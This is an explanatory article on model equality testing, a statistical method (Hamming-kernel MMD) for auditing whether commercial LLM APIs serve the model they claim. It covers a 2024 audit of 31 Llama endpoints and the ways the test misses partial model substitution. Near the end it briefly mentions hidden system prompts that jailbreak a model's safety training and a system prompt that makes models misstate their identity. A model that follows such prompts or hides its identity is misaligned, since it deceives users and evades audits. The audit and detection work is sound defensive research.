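# Model equality testing: checking statistically which model an API serves

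## What does model equality testing ask, and how does it compute an answer?

Model equality testing, often called MET in later papers, tests statistically whether a language model served over the internet behaves like the model the company says it is. An auditor sends the same prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, introduced the method and applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, 11 of which failed.

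### Why a service may not match the model it names

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT and Claude private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send a prompt and get text back. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Few people have enough for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI compete to run Llama models for everyone else. These companies are called providers, and one model offered by one provider is called an endpoint.

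A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens. At each step the model assigns every token a probability, and the software around it picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens. A user who sends the same prompt twice at temperature 1 will usually get two different completions, so an outside auditor cannot identify a model from a single completion. The auditor can instead compare two probability distributions over completions: the reference distribution P, which the named model produces under the expected settings, and the API distribution Q, which the endpoint actually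 produces.

Providers have several reasons to let Q differ from P. The most common is to save money. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a model with 70 billion weights that needs about 280 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight (fp32) needs only 35 at 4 bits (nf4 is one such format). A provider may also watermark its text, biasing the choice of tokens so that it can recognise its output later, or fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). When Gao and colleagues wrote, only two of the nine providers they studied disclosed an optimization that alters the distribution. Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching and Together AI mentioned quantization.

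Mistakes can have the same effect. The programmer Simon Willison observed in August 2025 that most AI labs leave quantization and format conversion of their open-weight models to the community and third-party providers, and that a lot can go wrong in the process. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the developer of the open-weight Kimi models looked into complaints about odd benchmark scores and found that misused decoding settings explained a significant portion of them. Companies can also make mistakes when serving their own models. Anthropic traced worse answers from Claude in August and September 2025 to three separate infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

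### What benchmark scores leave open

People usually check a provider by running a benchmark through its API and comparing the score with the published one. Gao and colleagues object that such audits mostly use multiple-choice or short-answer questions and greedy decoding, while customers mostly want long answers and often generate them by sampling.

Greedy decoding can hide large differences between two models because it always picks the most likely next word. Suppose the true model continues "I own a" with "cat" 55 percent of the time and "dog" 45 percent, while the endpoint's model gives "cat" 95 percent and "dog" 5 percent. Greedy decoding returns "cat" from both. In a thousand random samples, however, the true model would produce "dog" about 450 times and the endpoint's model about 50 times.

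A score also reduces each answer to pass or fail, so two models that fail the same coding problem get the same score for it, even if one writes wrong code and the other writes gibberish. Many tasks, such as summaries, dialogue and fiction, can't be scored automatically. Gao and colleagues wanted a check that customers could run on their own prompts, without a marking scheme, and with a known risk of falsely accusing a provider.

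### The formal problem

The auditor first fixes a task, consisting of a distribution π over m prompts and a maximum completion length of L tokens. They draw a prompt x from π, give it to the reference model, and record the completion y. They repeat this N times to get N prompt-completion pairs from P, then do the same with the endpoint, using the same decoding settings, to get N pairs from Q. In most of Gao and colleagues' simulations, m was 25, L was 50 tokens, and N was 250, or ten completions per prompt on average. Each prompt in those simulations was a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia with an instruction to continue the paragraph.

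Two hypotheses compete to explain the data:

H₀: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and completion y

H₁: the two sides differ for at least one pair

H₀, in short P = Q, is the null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the auditor keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. The p-value measures how hard. It is the probability of seeing a gap between the samples at least as large as the observed one if P and Q were in fact identical. The auditor chooses a threshold α in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null when the p-value falls below it. That caps the false positive rate: of all endpoints that truly match the reference, the test will flag at most a fraction α. (A p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3 percent chance that the provider is honest. The calculation contains nothing about how common dishonest providers are.)

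Power is the probability that the test flags an endpoint that differs. Unlike the false positive rate, it has no single value. It depends on the size and form of the difference and on how many completions the auditor collects. No test can have good power against every difference at a fixed sample size, as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) showed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. In their example, Q picks at random from a fixed list of m² random draws from P. An auditor who takes m draws from Q will more often than not see no repeats, and then has a genuine sample of P. A pass is therefore weak evidence of equality, and it covers only the chosen prompts, length and settings.

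A rejection is stronger evidence, but only that two distributions differ. A 4-bit copy, a wrong temperature setting or a server bug can each cause a rejection. The choice of P also matters, because an honest provider can serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so *API-TAIL* (2026) treats the null hypothesis as a set of distributions.

The formal problem has two practical uses, which differ only in where P comes from. To check an endpoint's fidelity, the auditor takes P from the published weights, run on their own machine. To check its stability over time, the auditor takes P from the same endpoint at an earlier date, which also works for closed models. Stability can fail without a swap, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes routine, non-adversarial operations that break the link between an endpoint and the model it once served, even though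 the provider considers the model unchanged. Checking stability is also more demanding because the auditor has to keep testing, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) argues that this test needs so many queries that continuous monitoring is prohibitively expensive.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Gao and colleagues measure the gap between P and Q with a single number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues had developed for comparing samples of almost any kind of data. Each completion becomes a list of numbers, called its features. The MMD is the squared distance between the average features under P and the average features under Q. (Gretton and colleagues use the name MMD for the distance itself, while Gao and colleagues use it for the square, which their test computes.) The name comes from an equivalent definition of the unsquared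 distance as the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, among all functions in a restricted class.

The lists of features can be astronomically long, but nobody has to write them out. Squaring the distance leaves only products of one completion's features with another's, and a kernel k(y, y′) computes that product directly, as a similarity score for two completions. Write y and y′ for independent completions from P, and z and z′ for independent completions from Q. Then

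MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E stands for the average. In words: take the typical similarity between two completions from P, add the typical similarity between two from Q, and subtract twice the typical similarity across the divide. If the sources are the same, completions resemble each other as much across the divide as within each side, and the result is zero.

Gao and colleagues set the kernel to zero unless both completions answer the same prompt, because comparing an answer about banking with one about horror films would only add noise. When all prompts are equally likely, the overall MMD is then proportional to the average of the MMDs for each prompt.

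The auditor never knows P and Q exactly and has to estimate the MMD from the 2N pairs in hand:

estimate = (average of k over pairs within the P sample) + (average of k over pairs within the Q sample) − 2 × (average of k over all cross pairs)

There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs of distinct completions within each sample and N² pairs across the two samples. The within-sample averages exclude comparisons of a completion with itself, which would always get the maximum score and so inflate the gap. This exclusion makes the estimate unbiased, meaning right on average. It also allows the estimate to be negative, as Gretton and colleagues note, although the true MMD cannot be.

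### Three kernels

The kernel defines how similar two completions are, so the choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect and how many completions it needs to detect them. For instance, if the only feature is whether a completion passes or fails, the MMD compares only accuracy, as a benchmark does.

The strictest kernel Gao and colleagues tried is the one-hot kernel, which scores 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. The MMD with this kernel compares the probabilities that P and Q give to each possible completion, so it is zero only when P = Q. Kernels with this guarantee are called universal, and the all-substrings kernel is also one of them. For every string of tokens, it multiplies the number of times the string occurs in one completion by the number in the other, then adds up the products. The completions "the cat" and "the dog" score 0 under the one-hot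 kernel and 1 under the all-substrings kernel, because they share "the".

A guarantee that holds with unlimited data can be of little use with 250 completions. For 25 prompts and 50-token completions, Llama 3 has more than 10²⁵⁶ possible prompt-completion pairs. Ten samples of a paragraph about a bank will almost never include the same 50 tokens twice. If no two completions match, all three averages in the estimate are zero, so the one-hot MMD is zero whatever model the endpoint serves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia prompts, at α = 0.05, the one-hot test detected watermarking, nf4 quantization and int8 (8-bit) quantization 4, 5 and 4 percent of the time, about as often as flagging 5 percent of endpoints at random would. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the rates were 46, 77 and 16 percent, presumably because short pieces of code sometimes repeat word for word.

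Exact matching works poorly when there are many possible outcomes, but it works well when there are few. *AgentProv* (2026) uses an exact-match kernel to compare which tool a model picks from a short menu. With so few possible answers, samples often repeat, and enough of them will reveal any difference in the choices.

The all-substrings kernel works better on long text, because different completions still share many fragments. But it is very slow, so Gao and colleagues cut their simulations for it from 100 runs to 20.

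The kernel they recommend, the Hamming kernel, is simpler than either. It pads the shorter of two completions with a special symbol, then counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the API returns only text, or the models split text into tokens differently, it compares characters instead. On the Wikipedia prompts where the one-hot kernel failed, the Hamming kernel detected the same three changes 100, 93 and 79 percent of the time. A kernel based on edit distance, which tolerates an inserted word, had detection rates of only 14 to 16 percent for Llama-3 8B. This is probably because its score shrinks exponentially with the number of edits, so only near-duplicates count as similar and it behaves much like the one-hot kernel.

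### What the Hamming kernel measures

The features behind the Hamming kernel are easy to state. For each position i and each token v there is one feature, equal to 1 if the completion has v at position i and 0 if not. Its average over P is the frequency pᵢ(v) with which P puts v at position i, and its average over Q is qᵢ(v). The squared distance between the averages is therefore

MMD(P, Q) = Σᵢ Σᵥ (pᵢ(v) − qᵢ(v))²

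summed over all positions and all tokens. The test compares two tables of token frequencies, position by position. For 50 tokens of Llama 3 text each table has about 6.4 million entries per prompt, most of them practically zero because only a few tokens make sense at any given point. That is still a lot to estimate, but the important entries are common tokens that recur across ten completions, whereas whole completions hardly ever recur.

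For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, "the cat" and "the dog". P gives each with probability 0.5, while Q gives "the cat" with probability 0.8 and "the dog" with probability 0.2. The first position is always "the" under both, so it contributes nothing. At the second position, the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" each differ by 0.3 between P and Q, so the MMD is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The similarity formula gives the same answer. Two completions from P agree on 1.5 positions on average, two from Q on 1.68, and one from each on 1.5, so the result is 1.5 + 1.68 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.18.

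Dividing by the length, 2, gives 0.09. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses this normalized form in its reproduction of the test. Normalizing makes completions of different lengths easier to compare, and it doesn't change the p-value because it rescales every result equally.

The Hamming kernel compares token frequencies at each position separately, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose P gives AA or BB, each half the time, and Q gives AB or BA, each half the time. The two sources never produce the same completion, but under both, A and B each appear half the time at each position. Every difference in the sum is therefore zero, so the MMD is zero, and more samples would not help the test tell P from Q. The one-hot and all-substrings kernels both give an MMD of 1 here.

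Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but accept it because, they argue, quantization, watermarking and fine-tuning tend to shift token frequencies somewhere. This is an empirical assumption about the changes providers make. It is reasonable for ordinary changes, since when a model picks its next token differently, the differences will rarely cancel out exactly at every position.

In theory, a different kernel can also close the gap. *Zero Flux* (2026), which compares high-dimensional discrete distributions in general, uses an exponential Hamming kernel, in which each mismatch multiplies the similarity by a factor c below 1. When one distribution produces AA or BB and the other produces AB or BA, the MMD is (1 − c)², which is never zero. But c approaches 1 as the text gets longer, so the MMD shrinks. With that paper's formula and its scale parameter set to 1, the MMD is about 0.15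 for completions of two tokens. If the same pattern sits inside an otherwise fixed completion of 50 tokens, the MMD falls to about 0.0004, which an auditor with ten samples per prompt is unlikely to detect.

### From a distance to a p-value

An estimated MMD means little until the auditor knows how large it tends to be by chance. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose the auditor draws four completions from each side and gets two cats and two dogs from P, and three cats and one dog from Q. Pairs of completions agree on an average of 1.33 positions within the P sample, 1.5 within the Q sample, and 1.5 across the two samples. The estimate is 1.33 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −0.17, although the true value is 0.18.

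Gao and colleagues describe two ways to find out what estimates chance alone would produce. For the results in their main text, they draw two samples of size N from P, compute the estimate between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. Because both samples come from P, the 1,000 values show how the estimate varies when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the one observed for the endpoint. This simulation requires many completions from P (they collected 15,000 per prompt from the full-precision models), but the auditor can reuse the simulated values for every endpoint that claims to serve the same model.

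The permutation procedure needs no further samples. The auditor pools the 2N pairs, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of N, and computes the estimate between the groups. If P = Q, the label "reference" or "endpoint" on a completion is arbitrary, so the original split should look like any other. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this interchangeability is why a permutation test keeps the false positive rate at the level the auditor chose.

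There are 70 ways to divide the eight completions above into two groups of four. Sixty give a statistic of −0.17 and ten give 1.00. Every division gives a value at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 1 and the auditor has no evidence of a difference. Even the most lopsided division, four cats against one cat and three dogs, would have a p-value of 10/70, or 0.14. With 250 completions a side, each frequency varies by chance by only about 0.03, a tenth of the real gap of 0.3, so the test can detect the gap.

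Permutation may in principle reduce power, but power stayed about the same when Gao and colleagues reran their experiments that way on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, with 100 shuffles per test. This helps anyone checking stability over time, who often has only the completions they saved on the earlier date and cannot collect more. The usage example for Gao and colleagues' Python package, also called *Model Equality Testing*, follows the same procedure. The user supplies two sets of completions, the code converts them to characters and pads them to a common length, and after 100 shuffles it prints a p-value to compare with 0.05. The test does not use log probabilities, the model's own scores for possible next tokens, so it works on APIs that return only text, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

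## How well does the test detect known changes, and what did it find in commercial APIs?

Before testing any company's API, Gao and colleagues measured the power of the Hamming MMD test on changes they had made themselves. The reference was a published model at full precision (fp32). An altered copy, either quantized to 16, 8 or 4 bits (fp16, int8, nf4) or watermarked, stood in for the endpoint. Both models completed the Wikipedia task described earlier, with ten sets of prompts in five languages, a temperature of 1 and an α of 0.05. The researchers ran 100 simulated audits for each comparison and counted the rejections. With ten completions per prompt, the median power across the alterations was 77.4 percent.

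### How much power depends on the model

The results vary widely around that median. The table gives the percentage of simulated audits in which the test flagged each altered copy. The last column is the false positive rate, measured by comparing the fp32 model with itself.

| Model | Watermark | nf4 | int8 | Unaltered fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
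| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
| OLMo 7B | 47 | 99 | 36 | 6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75 | 63 | 24 | 6 |

The test detected 8-bit quantization 79 percent of the time on Llama-3 8B but only 8 percent of the time on its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, which is close to the false positive rate. It detected every case on both 70B models. So an auditor can't assume that a test that worked on one model will work on the next version.

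Gemma's low figures could mean that quantization barely changes its text, or that it changes the text in ways the Hamming kernel misses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the first explanation. It compared the Hamming MMD test with two tests that use the reference model's token rankings, and none of the three reliably detected 8-bit Gemma or 8-bit Mistral.

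The perfect scores should also be read with caution because, as Gao and colleagues note, the 70B models quantize poorly. Their int8 copy of Llama-3 70B scattered the fragment "ed" through its sentences, and one nf4 copy continued a paragraph about the Libyan Stock Exchange with the word "Course" and a long row of exclamation marks. A customer would notice such errors without a statistical test. The quantized copies were made with Transformers, a widely used software library, and a provider using a more careful method would presumably be harder to catch.

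The test's power also depends on the prompts. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected int8 every time with French or Spanish Wikipedia prompts, but only 11 percent of the time with English ones. Using more prompts increased power, provided the number of completions grew in proportion. Collecting more completions from the reference alone, which costs the auditor no API fees, helped only slightly.

The test was worst at detecting fp16. Its power was low at ten completions per prompt and rose only slowly as that number grew to 100, while some of the other tests eventually detected the change every time. Gao and colleagues infer that the Hamming kernel does not capture the differences between fp16 and fp32 well. This mattered little for their audit because they count serving a model in fp16 as honest.

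Comparing characters instead of tokens, as the audit had to, was a bigger problem. Fifty tokens become a string padded to about 1,000 characters, and one extra letter near the start shifts every character after it. On Llama-3 8B, power fell from 100 to 62 percent for watermarking, from 93 to 38 percent for nf4 and from 79 to 30 percent for int8. Collecting 50 completions per prompt instead of ten raised power to 100, 100 and 96 percent, respectively. Gao and colleagues estimate that an audit of that size would still have cost less than $5 per endpoint.

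### Fine-tuning, temperature and swapped models

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on two sets of 1,000 examples, one of Wikipedia text like the test prompts and one of computer code. After one pass through the data, or 42 weight updates, the test flagged the model more than half the time, even when it had been trained on code, which the test prompts did not contain. When the right model was served at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test detected the change 97 to 100 percent of the time.

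To simulate outright replacement, the researchers compared Llama and Mistral models with a pool of 13 models, including five from OpenAI. With ten completions per prompt, the test compared characters and detected every swap between model families 100 percent of the time. Within the Llama family, it detected swaps 53 to 100 percent of the time. The lowest rate was for serving Llama-3.1 8B under the name of Llama-3.1 70B, a swap that would save a dishonest provider a lot of money. In the previous generation, Llama-3, the test detected the equivalent swap 98 percent of the time.

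### The audit of July and August 2024

Between 4 July and 27 August 2024, Gao and colleagues collected completions from nine providers: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, Perplexity, Replicate, Deepinfra, Anyscale, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. They tested 31 endpoints serving the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. They tested all four models at seven providers, two at Replicate, and only one at Anyscale because it withdrew its endpoints that August.

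All endpoints answered 25 Wikipedia prompts. Most of the 8B endpoints also answered 20 programming problems from HumanEval and 20 chatbot instructions from the UltraChat collection, with up to 250 tokens per answer. The most expensive endpoint was Azure's Llama-3 70B, at $0.14 for the Wikipedia prompts and $0.93 for UltraChat. All three sets together cost less than two cents on Fireworks' Llama-3 8B.

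Gao and colleagues used a stricter decision rule than in the simulations. They lowered α to 0.01 and, for endpoints tested on three prompt sets, divided it by three to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 1 percent. An endpoint that failed on any set failed overall. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated the tests on ten samples of completions and failed an endpoint only if the average rejection rate was at least 50 percent. However, the samples all came from the same pool of about 250 completions per prompt, so the repeats could not correct for anything unusual about the days of collection.

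The reference also had to receive the same input as the endpoints. Before a chat model sees a prompt, software wraps it in standard text called a chat template, and the default template for Llama-3.1 includes the current date. The prompt lengths that providers reported matched the older Llama-3 template instead, so Gao and colleagues used that one in their own copies. With the default template, they would have compared answers to different prompts and might have failed endpoints for that reason alone.

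### Two versions of honest service

Nobody had told the providers to run Llama at 32 bits, and 16 bits is a common choice. Gao and colleagues therefore used two references, P₁ for fp32 and P₂ for fp16, and a composite null hypothesis that accepts either:

H₀: Q = P₁ or Q = P₂

They tested the endpoint against each reference, obtained p-values p₁ and p₂, and rejected H₀ only if both were below α.

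Running two tests does not raise the risk of a false alarm above α, because both must reject. If the endpoint serves fp32, the test against P₁ rejects with probability at most α, so the probability that both tests reject is also at most α. The same argument works for fp16, so the auditor never needs to know which of the two the provider uses. The later *API-TAIL* counts more configurations as honest.

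Using two references lowers the test's power, since it now misses an altered model that is similar enough to either one. Gao and colleagues measured this by putting their own altered copies through the full audit procedure. The next table gives the rejection rates, in percent, for the endpoints and for those copies. A dash means the audit did not cover the endpoint.

| Source | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
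|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Anyscale | 2 | – | – | – |
| Azure | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Deepinfra | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fireworks | 0 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Groq | 1 | 75 | 0 | 59 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replicate | 2 | – | 48 | – |
| Together | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| *Own nf4 copy* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *Own int8 copy* | 0 | 12 | 100 | 92 |
| *Own watermarked copy* | 12 | 45 | 50 | 6 |
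| *Own fp16 copy* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Own fp32 copy* | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The 6 percent rate for the fp32 copy of Llama-3.1 8B is above the intended limit of 1 percent, so the guarantee did not fully hold in practice. That rate is still far below the 50 percent that counts as a failure.

### The 11 failures

All four Amazon endpoints and all four Perplexity endpoints failed, along with Groq's two Llama-3.1 models and Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B. The other 20 endpoints passed.

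Most verdicts were clear, but three were close. Groq's Llama-3.1 70B failed with a rejection rate of 59 percent and Amazon's Llama-3 70B failed with 58 percent, while Replicate's Llama-3 70B passed with 48 percent. In the same paper's breakdown by prompt set, the Amazon endpoint's rejection rate on Wikipedia is only 32 percent, which would have been a pass. Wikipedia is the only set listed there for the 70B models. It is safer to treat all three verdicts as undecided.

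Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that Liang did the work in his role at Stanford, and that nobody shared the topic or results with Together or any other audited provider before publication. Gao and colleagues released their code and about a million completions, including those from the APIs, so outsiders can recompute the verdicts, although they can't repeat the data collection.

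### What the verdicts say about causes

Together's results also show that a pass is only weak evidence of equality. Gao and colleagues collected their Llama-3.1 samples from Together's "Turbo" endpoints, the only ones on offer at the time. According to Together AI's *Llama 3.1* (2024), these endpoints use FP8, an 8-bit format. They passed while openly running at lower precision than either reference. The test could easily have missed int8 too, especially on the two 8B models, where it flagged the auditors' own int8 copies 0 and 12 percent of the time. Passes on the 70B models are evidence against that form of int8, but provide little evidence about watermarking.

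A failed test does not identify the cause. Together AI's *Announcing Together Inference Engine 2.0 with new Turbo and Lite endpoints* (2024) described Fireworks and Groq as serving quantized models by default. Together is a competitor, but Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably* confirms that the company offers both quantized and unquantized models. Quantization might therefore explain why Fireworks's Llama-3.1 8B failed, but so might semantic caching, which Fireworks had also disclosed and which reuses stored answers for similar prompts. The test cannot distinguish between these two causes.

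Perplexity's completions varied less than the reference model's. One prompt was an unfinished reference to a book of interviews with horror-film veterans. Of the reference model's three published samples, two gave different publishers and years, and one gave neither a publisher nor a year. All three Perplexity samples continued with "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988". Gao and colleagues think this lack of variety points to some form of caching or a wrongly implemented temperature setting. If they are right, Perplexity may have been running the correct weights, even though its results were the most extreme of any provider's.

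### Difference and harm

The MMD is more useful to a customer than a p-value for judging how large a difference is, because with enough completions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. From 100 completions per prompt, Gao and colleagues estimated an MMD of 0.03 between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the fp32 reference. That is about the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and slightly less than the distance to two other small models, Phi-3 Mini and OLMo 7B (0.04 each). It does not suggest that Perplexity was serving GPT-3.5 Turbo, because two models can be equally far from the reference and still be very different from each other.

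Distances also help when the auditor has no reference. Gao and colleagues could not run Llama 3.1 405B, so they compared the Amazon, Deepinfra, Fireworks and Together services with one another, and found smaller gaps than among providers of the earlier Llama models. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the published weights, since all the providers could have made the same change.

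Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval, where software can check the code. The relationship was moderate, with the MMD accounting for about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gaps (R² = 0.392). The MMD predicted the size of the gap but not which service was more accurate.

For Llama-3.1 8B, the fp32 reference solved 67 percent of the problems. Fireworks' endpoint solved 68 percent, even though it failed the audit with a rejection rate of 100 percent. Among the other endpoints that failed, Amazon's solved 52 percent, Groq's 26 percent and Perplexity's 6 percent. For at least Groq and Perplexity, failing the audit coincided with a large loss of accuracy on this task. However, the fp16 reference, which the audit accepts as legitimate, solved only 39 percent, less than Amazon's endpoint. These scores are a rough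 guide to quality because there were just 20 problems and the prompt strictly required models to output only the completion.

Fireworks AI's own measurements fit the same pattern. The company quantized Llama 3.1 8B at four increasingly aggressive levels and measured how far each version's output distribution was from the 16-bit model's, using KL divergence. While the model was reading a prompt, the divergence grew almost fivefold from the mildest level to the harshest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, began at 67.6 percent, rose slightly at the second level and ended at 66.1. Fireworks sells quantized models, so it has an interest in that result, but it also warns against relying on steady scores. Quantization can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so the total can stay level while many answers change.

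Gao and colleagues suggest that when the MMD is large, the customer should read some of the completions and judge their quality. This is most useful for tasks that software cannot score.

### The verdicts as history

The audit describes endpoints as they were in the summer of 2024, and providers change their systems often. By October 2024, for example, Together had switched to the Llama-3.1 chat template that includes the date. Fireworks AI's current documentation page, *Quantization*, explains how customers can check a model's default precision and warns that quantization may slightly change the output.

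Later comparisons do not reproduce the 2024 ranking. In November 2025, *DiFR* tested Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero with 2,000 prompts and found Groq's service close to a 16-bit reference and Deepinfra's further away, whereas in 2024 Groq's had failed and Deepinfra's had passed. The providers may have changed their systems, or the two methods may be sensitive to different things. A benchmark chart that Willison reproduced in August 2025 covers a different model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Its median scores on a mathematics contest were 93.3 percent for Fireworks, Deepinfra and Together, 86.7 for Groq and 83.3 for Amazon. Azure, which had passed every test in 2024, scored 80. Audits have become much cheaper. *Forty Questions* (2026) covered 96 endpoints of 13 open models for $7.20, although its text does not name the third-party providers.

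## When does the test accuse an honest provider or miss a dishonest one?

The Hamming MMD test can fail a provider over a single missing space. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on Hugging Face's Mistral 7B endpoint, it rejected the endpoint in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21.1 percent.

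The missing space moved every later character by one position, so "The cat" with a leading space and "The cat" without one do not match at any position. Zhu and colleagues' own test, which does not compare positions, rejected only 18.8 percent of the time with the space still missing.

Even 21.1 percent is well above the 5 percent that α is supposed to allow. But when the researchers ran the same models on two types of GPU in their own lab, the Hamming MMD test told the two GPUs' outputs apart 8 to 14 percent of the time. They counted an endpoint as different only if the rejection rate passed 50 percent, much as Gao and colleagues had done. A customer who runs the test once can't estimate a rejection rate, so they don't have this protection against false alarms.

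### Templates and hidden instructions

An auditor often has to guess what text the provider puts around the prompt. Gao and colleagues inferred the chat template from reported prompt lengths, but this evidence is indirect because two templates can have the same length. The guess can also go out of date, as it did when Together AI switched templates later in 2024.

Many providers also add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. *AgentProv* tested the effect of adding system prompts to five models without changing their weights. The Hamming MMD test flagged 67 percent of these cases, and Zhu and colleagues' test flagged 53 percent. AgentProv's own test, which compares the model's choices of tool, flagged 7 percent. A system prompt changes the wording of an answer more readily than it changes those choices.

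The 67 percent are false alarms if the provider promised only the right weights. But Zhu and colleagues treat a hidden system prompt as something an audit should catch. They tested system prompts that "jailbreak" a model, meaning that they bypass its safety training, and both their test and the Hamming MMD test detected these reliably. A test that is insensitive to system prompts might miss them.

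### Same weights, different software

Providers also choose the software that runs the model. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models through six such programs, with the same GPU, 16-bit weights, prompts and greedy decoding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored from 61.9 to 78.5 percent depending on the program. Most gaps were much smaller, and Qwen3 30B's scores on the same problems differed by 0.1 percentage points. Pape and colleagues trace the differences to default settings that alter the model's token scores but that a user can correct, and to speed optimizations that change how the computer rounds numbers.

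A small rounding difference can change an answer. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B and greedy decoding, *BlockLock* (2026) recorded one token's raw score moving from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the order of two candidate tokens and changed the rest of the answer. Sampling softens the effect because a small change in score shifts the probabilities only slightly. If two tokens each have a 50 percent probability at temperature 1, lowering one score by 0.125 reduces that token's probability to about 47 percent.

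An auditor can't rely on checking for identical greedy answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several APIs and found that the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. They also doubt the Hamming MMD test, because it can show large distances even for a reputable provider such as Together AI. But the test may have detected a real difference in that case, since Together openly ran some of its endpoints in FP8.

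A sensitive enough test can detect a difference between almost any two providers of the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level GPU code. The strict null hypothesis, P = Q, is therefore rarely exactly true, even for an honest provider. Honest providers often pass because the samples are too small to reveal such differences.

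### Mixing in a second model

Small samples protect dishonest providers too, especially those that use a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the provider answers a random fraction q of requests with another model, whose distribution is R, and the rest with the right one:

Q = (1 − q)P + qR

The average features mix in the same proportions. If μ stands for the average features of a distribution, then

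μ(P) − μ(Q) = μ(P) − (1 − q)μ(P) − qμ(R) = q(μ(P) − μ(R))

The MMD is the squared length of this difference, so

MMD(P, Q) = q² × MMD(P, R)

When another model writes 20 percent of the answers, the MMD is only 4 percent of what it would be under full substitution. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, full substitution gave an MMD of 0.18. With 20 percent substitution, "cat" appears 56 percent of the time instead of the reference's 50, and the MMD is 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072.

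To compensate, the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many completions. The chance error in each token frequency shrinks as 1/√N, and because the MMD is built from squares, its chance error shrinks as 1/N. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio therefore requires increasing N by a factor of 1/q². An audit that needed 250 completions to detect full substitution needs about 6,250 to detect 20 percent substitution and 25,000 to detect 10 percent.

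At the rate Gao and colleagues estimated, 250 completions per prompt would cost under $25 per endpoint, so money is not the main obstacle. But a larger sample also reveals smaller harmless differences. If two honest deployments differ by more than 4 percent of the distance between the right model and the substitute, an auditor can't tell from the size of the MMD whether a harmless difference or a substitution caused it, however many completions they collect.

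Cai and colleagues measured the test's loss of power on Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B by mixing answers from int8 copies with answers from the originals. They chose these models because the test could detect full substitution on them. When 20 percent of the answers came from the int8 copies, power fell to about 5 percent, the same as the false positive rate. On smaller models, power stayed below 20 percent even when all the answers came from the int8 copy.

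The other text-based methods tested were no better at detecting quantization. Classifiers trained on 10,000 samples from each version distinguished the answers of 8-bit copies from those of the originals with 48.7 to 51.7 percent accuracy, which is about chance. Earlier work had reached about 98 percent with unrelated models. When asked what they were, models revealed at most their family and developer, and a system prompt telling them to claim to be Llama usually hid even those. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, and its FP8 copy scored 77.8 percent.

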